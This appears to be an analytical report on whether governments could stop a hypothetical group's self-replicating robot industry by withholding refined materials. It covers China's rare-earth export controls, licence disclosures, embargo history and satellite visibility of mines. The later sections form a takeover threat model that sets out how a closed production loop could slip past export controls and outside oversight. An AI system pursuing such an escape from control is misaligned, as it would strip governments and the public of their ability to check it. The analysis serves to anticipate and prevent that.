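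A self-replicating robot industry that doubles every year and builds its own smelters would outgrow an average American copper mine once it made 290,000 robots a year. Five years later, it would need 32 such mines. Other buyers also want good copper mines, and their demand was the main reason the value of mining takeovers rose by 20% in 2025.

Large takeovers also need official approval. In June 2025, a Japanese company completed its purchase of an American steelmaker only after the US government attached conditions. A group with an openly military aim would probably not get approval. Governments and sellers could also refuse to supply it with metal, as "Whether a small group could be cut off from refined materials" discusses.

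## Whether a small group could be cut off from refined materials

A group that buys its metal can keep doubling its output for years before prices rise sharply, but only while producers will sell to it. The last premise of the argument from mining is that sellers or governments could refuse. Producers know their big customers and governments control exports, so one or the other should notice a dangerous build-up of robots and withhold materials to stop it. To succeed, a government has to see the purchases, understand what they are for, control enough of the supply, and keep blocking sales until the group gives up or falls behind.

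### Which materials one country could withhold

China is the largest refiner of most of the materials in a robot, but its share of world output varies by material, from about half to nearly all.

| Material | China's share | What a buyer could do if China refused |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | Just over half | Buy from dozens of other countries, or melt scrap |
| Aluminium | About 60% | Buy from India, Russia, Canada or the Gulf states |
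| Copper | 50% of smelting capacity | Buy from Chile, Japan or Congo, or use aluminium |
| Polysilicon | About 93% | Buy from Germany, Malaysia or the US, or use other power |
| Rare earths | 85% of refining | Buy from Malaysia or the US |
| NdFeB magnets | 92% | Buy from Japan, or use weaker magnets |
| Battery graphite | Over 90% | Use another anode material |
| Gallium | Nearly all | Use ordinary silicon chips |

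*Elon Musk says Tesla will have 'thousands' of Optimus robots* (McKenna, 2025) cites the Aspen Institute for the magnet figure, which dates from 2023. Refining is still becoming more concentrated for most minerals. The IEA finds that the top refining country's average share, excluding rare earths, rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

Countries other than China make almost 900 million tonnes of steel a year, about twenty times what ten million robots and their plant would need. Dozens of governments would have to act together to deny a group steel, aluminium or copper, and the embargo could fail if a single large producer kept selling. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, but oil companies redirected oil from elsewhere, so the two countries lost little more oil than their neighbours did. The main damage came from a general cut in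 production, which helped to quadruple the price for everyone.

Magnets are much easier to withhold. Factories outside China make perhaps 20,000 tonnes a year. A group that bought a tenth of that could make about 550,000 robots a year, compared with 7 million if it bought a tenth of the world's magnets. A replication loop that doubles every year would reach the lower limit three and a half years before the higher one.

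However, the materials that are easiest to withhold are also the easiest for a robot builder to do without. For example, robots can use ferrite magnets instead of rare-earth magnets, though this makes them heavier. Steel, aluminium and copper have no comparable substitutes in building a factory, but dozens of countries sell them. China could therefore easily make a group's robots worse, but it would need help from many other countries to stop the group from building them.

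Refineries give a government power even over people who control a mine. In October 2024, the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force in northern Myanmar, captured a mining district that had supplied roughly half of the world's heavy rare earths. The ore was refined across the border in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese officials had threatened to stop buying it unless the rebels gave up trying to take the town of Bhamo. The threat had not yet stopped the rebels, who were still fighting for the town at the time.

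### China's export controls of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require an export licence for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers their oxides, alloys, compounds and mixtures, according to a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing (Zhou, 2026). Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in robot magnets, are not on the list, so the controls mainly affect magnets with added dysprosium or terbium.

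In October 2025, China announced much broader export controls, which added five more rare earths and applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. They also covered graphite anode materials and high-energy lithium-ion batteries, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that officials would, by default, deny any application involving a foreign military user. China suspended the October controls a few weeks later as part of a trade truce.

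| Controls | What they cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 ban on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
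| November 2026 | Some legged robots and their joints, with related software and know-how | In force from 29 December 2026 |

China had suspended its new rare earth controls and its export controls on dual-use strategic metals for a year. In November 2026, while trade talks continued, it extended each suspension by only two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). A group that depended on these materials couldn't be sure of its supply for even one doubling.

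### What buyers had to disclose

The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but the foreign customer must supply most of the evidence. ThePrint's *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets* describes forms that call for photographs showing where the minerals are in a product, manufacturing diagrams and customer details. Some applicants also had to report their production for the past three years and forecast it for the next three. Johnson, in *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, also lists chemical compositions, processing methods and photographs of production lines.

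A self-replicating industry that doubled its output every year would look unusual on such a form, because an honest application would show production rising 32-fold from the first year listed to the last. The licences also run for only six months, in which time the industry's needs would grow by 41%, so officials would see a larger request every time. *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items*, from the magnet supplier Advanced Magnets, says the main review usually takes up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, during which the industry would grow by 13%.

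Beijing also signalled that if buyers ordered more than they needed for production, it would suspect them of smuggling the surplus to the United States or to military users. As a result, large German companies had almost entirely given up on emergency stockpiles. This would make it hard for a group to buy several years' worth of magnets in advance, at least from China.

The controls did hold up supplies. In a survey of 22 companies in September 2025, the European Chamber of Commerce in China found that the ministry had approved 19 of their 141 applications, or about 13%. The companies expected 46 production shutdowns that month. Firms with problems are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so this figure may understate the general approval rate. China Services Info reports that China has been approving civilian applications promptly, but the IEA finds that some car makers had to cut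 or temporarily stop production after April 2025.

The German embassy in Beijing gave Chinese officials a list of priority applicants, which helped large manufacturers get licences fast enough to keep running, while smaller firms without lobbyists waited longer. A rich robot company with government backing would probably have been among the first to get licences.

Most of this information went to China. The German economy ministry sent companies a questionnaire asking what they had disclosed, and got no answers. The European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) lets firms register their licence requests, but its purpose is to help them get the materials. Western governments may therefore know less than China about who in their own countries is buying magnets.

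### Tesla and the other robot makers

Tesla is the best-known case of export controls affecting a humanoid robot maker. On 22 April 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the motors in Optimus's arms needed rare-earth magnets and that Tesla was trying to get a Chinese export licence for them. He said that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military purpose, and that "they're just going into a humanoid robot". McKenna cites a Shanghai lawyer who expected licences for the United States to take at least six months. Musk still predicted thousands of robots by the end of the year.

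By August 2026, Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. The problems Lambert describes are fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that can't maintain quality at volume. In October, Musk put off customer deliveries until late 2027 because of problems with the hands, durability and AI (Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Either China granted the licences or Tesla found other magnets. The controls may have delayed Tesla by some months in 2025, but that delay is hard to separate from the robot's other problems.

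It is also a weak test, because making a few hundred robots a week takes only one or two tonnes of magnets. Tesla wants to eventually make about 20,000 a week, which would take about 3,700 tonnes of magnets a year, or 1.5% of world output. China could easily notice and refuse an order of that size.

China now restricts exports of some robots as well. From 29 December 2026, exporters need a licence for legged robots above certain limits, such as a weight of 80 kilograms or a speed of 20 kilometres an hour. The hardware rule leaves out most two-legged robots, but the rules on software and know-how apply to every type, including humanoids (Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026)). They cover robot operating systems, simulators, systems for training AI models, and designs for arms and hands. The commerce ministry says that the controlled items have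 military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve applications that meet its requirements (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)).

None of these controls would stop a group inside China, because it could buy magnets, gearboxes and finished robots domestically. About 95% of humanoid robots come from China (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). Export controls therefore don't apply in the place with the best supplies for a replication loop, and only the Chinese government could cut such a group off.

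### What the price gaps show

In spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. The gap is most extreme for yttrium, which the investment manager Sprott priced at about $1,650 per kilogram in North America on 17 November 2026, roughly 185 times the Chinese price of $9 (*Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026)).

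These price gaps are good evidence that the controls work. If traders could get large amounts out of China, they would buy at the Chinese price and sell abroad until the two prices were close. The markets are small, so a few desperate buyers can exaggerate a gap, but a fivefold difference a year after the controls began suggests that the amount getting out is small compared with demand.

A robot builder could afford the higher prices. A humanoid with the most heat-resistant magnets needs about 75 grams of dysprosium or terbium, which would cost $300 even at $4,000 per kilogram. A modest leak could also supply many robots, since 7.5 tonnes would be enough for 100,000. But a leak doesn't double every year, so it would help a group at the start and soon become too small for its growing number of robots.

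The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 rules, which are suspended, could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk if enforced in full, in the car, high-tech, defence and energy industries. This figure is the value of the production exposed to the controls, so the actual loss would be smaller if manufacturers got licences, drew on stocks or redesigned their products.

The $6.5 trillion measures the harm China could do by restricting supply to everyone. Refusing to supply one small group would cost the rest of the world almost nothing, and the sellers would lose only one customer. A government could keep up such a refusal for much longer than a general embargo, because an embargo gives every other country a reason to find new suppliers.

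### How past embargoes turned out

The last time China restricted rare-earth exports, large amounts leaked out anyway. The Chinese government reported in 2012 that foreign customs offices had recorded 35% more rare earths arriving from China in 2006 than its own had recorded leaving. The excess was 59% in 2007 and 36% in 2008. China has since merged its many rare-earth producers into a few state-controlled groups, which are easier to supervise.

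Embargoes also create new suppliers. Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010 after a collision between a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese patrol ships, though China denied ordering an embargo. The next year, Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company. Lynas's Malaysian refinery did not reach its designed output until 2016, and China still supplied over half of Japan's rare earths a decade after the stoppage.

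The present controls are having a similar effect. The US Department of Defense has guaranteed MP Materials, the owner of the Mountain Pass mine, at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The IEA estimates that a diversified supply of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion of investment over the next decade, which the largest technology companies could afford. But the magnet factories now planned outside the dominant supplier could use only a third of the rare earths that mines outside it are expected to produce in 2035. New supply on that timetable would help a group whose industry doubles every ten years far more than one whose industry doubles every year.

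Replacement can be faster when the technology already exists. Before the First World War, Germany imported much of the nitrogen it needed for explosives and fertiliser as saltpetre from Chile. The British blockade stopped this trade in 1914. The chemical company BASF had been making ammonia from air at Oppau since 1913, so it copied the process at a much larger plant at Leuna. That plant delivered its first ammonia in April 1917, about eleven months after construction began. Germany was a major industrial state with many of the world's best chemists, but a group with capable AI and working robots might have similar advantages.

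Governments can also buy up a material when they can't ban its sale. In the Second World War, Germany got most of its tungsten, a metal used in cutting tools and armour-piercing shells, from neutral Portugal and Spain. Britain and the United States bought as much of the ore as they could to keep it from Germany, and the price in Portugal rose more than tenfold between 1940 and late 1941. Germany kept buying until Portugal banned exports in June 1944. This method would suit a small market such as magnets but would be far too expensive for steel.

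An embargo can also provoke an attack. The United States stopped selling scrap iron to Japan in October 1940 and oil in the summer of 1941. It had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and Japan had perhaps two years' worth in stock when the sales stopped. That December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and within months it had captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. A group with a large robot army might try to take what it couldn't buy. Refusing supplies is therefore safer while the group is still weak, but that is also when it is hardest to tell that the group is a threat.

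### Whether a government would recognise the threat

A dangerous group and an ordinary robot company would place much the same orders. Tesla plans to make 20,000 robots a week, or more than a million a year, and few people think it intends to overpower the United States. Keeping the robots instead of selling them would not be suspicious either, since Tesla has kept most of the Optimus robots made so far for testing, training and data collection. A government would have to judge what the robots are for, which is hard to tell from customs forms.

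Governments are paying attention to robots. The United States banned imports of Chinese robots in 2026, and China threatened to retaliate and could use rare earths to do so (Stan (2026), *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*). But both countries are looking mainly for foreign rivals. Governments are more likely to subsidize a domestic company that builds robots quickly than to investigate it, especially if they think they are in a race.

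Even a worried government may find it hard to act against a company that has broken no law. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and the companies got their mills back. A legislature could give the government the power it needs, but that takes time, and a company worth trillions of dollars would lobby hard against it.

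Size also protects a company because cutting it off hurts its customers. When the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018, the world price rose by about 30% in two weeks, even though Rusal made only about 6% of the world's aluminium. European manufacturers protested, and the US Treasury repeatedly postponed the deadlines before lifting the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main owner gave up control. If factories and hospitals came to depend on one group's robots, cutting the group off could hurt them just as badly.

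### How visible mines and smelters are

A group that makes its own metal can do without an export licence but needs a lot of land for solar panels. The table is based on the earlier example of 5 tonnes of plant and 28 kilowatts of solar panels per robot, and on an assumed 1.5 hectares of land per megawatt of panels.

| | 10,000 robots a year | 1 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.28 gigawatts, 4 square kilometres | 28 gigawatts, 420 square kilometres |
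| Copper ore at a grade of 0.5% | 0.4 million tonnes a year | 41 million tonnes a year |
| Power for aluminium smelting | 5 megawatts | Nearly 500 megawatts |

At 10,000 robots a year, all this would look like a small mine with an ordinary solar farm. At a million, the panels would cover an area comparable to the world's largest solar parks, and the copper mill would produce enough wet waste each year to cover more than a square kilometre 20 metres deep. A loop that doubles every year would grow from the first size to the second in less than seven years.

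Nobody could hide the larger operation. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every five days, in enough detail to show a new pit or waste dam, and anyone can download the images. Since 2019, the British company Earth-i has monitored most of the world's copper smelters by satellite to see whether they are running, which helps metal traders predict the copper price. Other satellites can detect the sulphur dioxide that smelters emit. By 2016, scientists had used a NASA instrument to locate about 500 large sources of the gas, including about 50 smelters, though modern smelters capture most of the gas they produce.

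Much of the evidence is also in documents. A legal mine needs a mining right, an environmental permit and usually a grid connection, and its neighbours tend to know about it long before it opens. But a permit or a photograph of a copper mine only shows that someone is mining copper. An analyst would have to connect the mine, the smelter and the robot factory to the same owner, then notice that hardly any of the metal was for sale.

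Mines are much easier to detect than to close. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness used satellite images to count over 2,700 pools for extracting rare earths at almost 300 sites in northern Myanmar. Many of the mines were illegal, but militias allied with the army controlled the area, and the mining continued.

### Whether a closed loop would escape control

A group that buys finished metal needs only about 5 kilowatts of solar panels per robot, rather than the 28 it would need if it mined and refined its own, and it needs no pit, waste dam or smelter. Its purchases leave records, but each supplier has records only of its own sales. If the group made its own metal, it would stop leaving these records, but it would have to build facilities that any government could see from orbit.

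If the group mined and refined its own materials, foreign sellers would lose most of their influence over it. The government of the country where the mines are would gain influence, because it could withdraw permits, cut the power or send in the police. China closed the Jianxiawo lithium mine even though it belonged to CATL, one of the country's most important companies. Aluminium smelters are especially vulnerable to power cuts, because the metal in their pots can freeze within hours. A group on solar power would not depend on the grid, but it couldn't move its panels, pits and smelters out of the government's reach.

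Much therefore depends on the host government. If it supports the group, is too weak to resist it or has fallen under its control, other countries would have to rely on sanctions, threats or force. Sanctions would have little effect on a fully closed production loop, which needs no outside supplies, but they would still matter if the loop were only nearly closed. It would then most likely still need outside computer chips, which are the hardest part to make and come from very few companies.

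The group would be easiest to stop while it was building its own mines and refineries, because it would still need outside steel, machines and expertise, and its construction sites would already be visible. China's suspended rules of October 2025 include one aimed at this stage. Clark Hill's *China Expands Export Controls on Rare Earths, Magnets, and High-Tech Materials* reports that Chinese citizens and companies would need permission to give substantial help to rare-earth mines, separation plants or magnet factories abroad. In the compressed schedules, this stage lasts at least 15 months for a shallow copper mine and three years for a deep one, and ordinary permitting would make it much longer. Export controls would no longer be useful against the group once its mines were producing.
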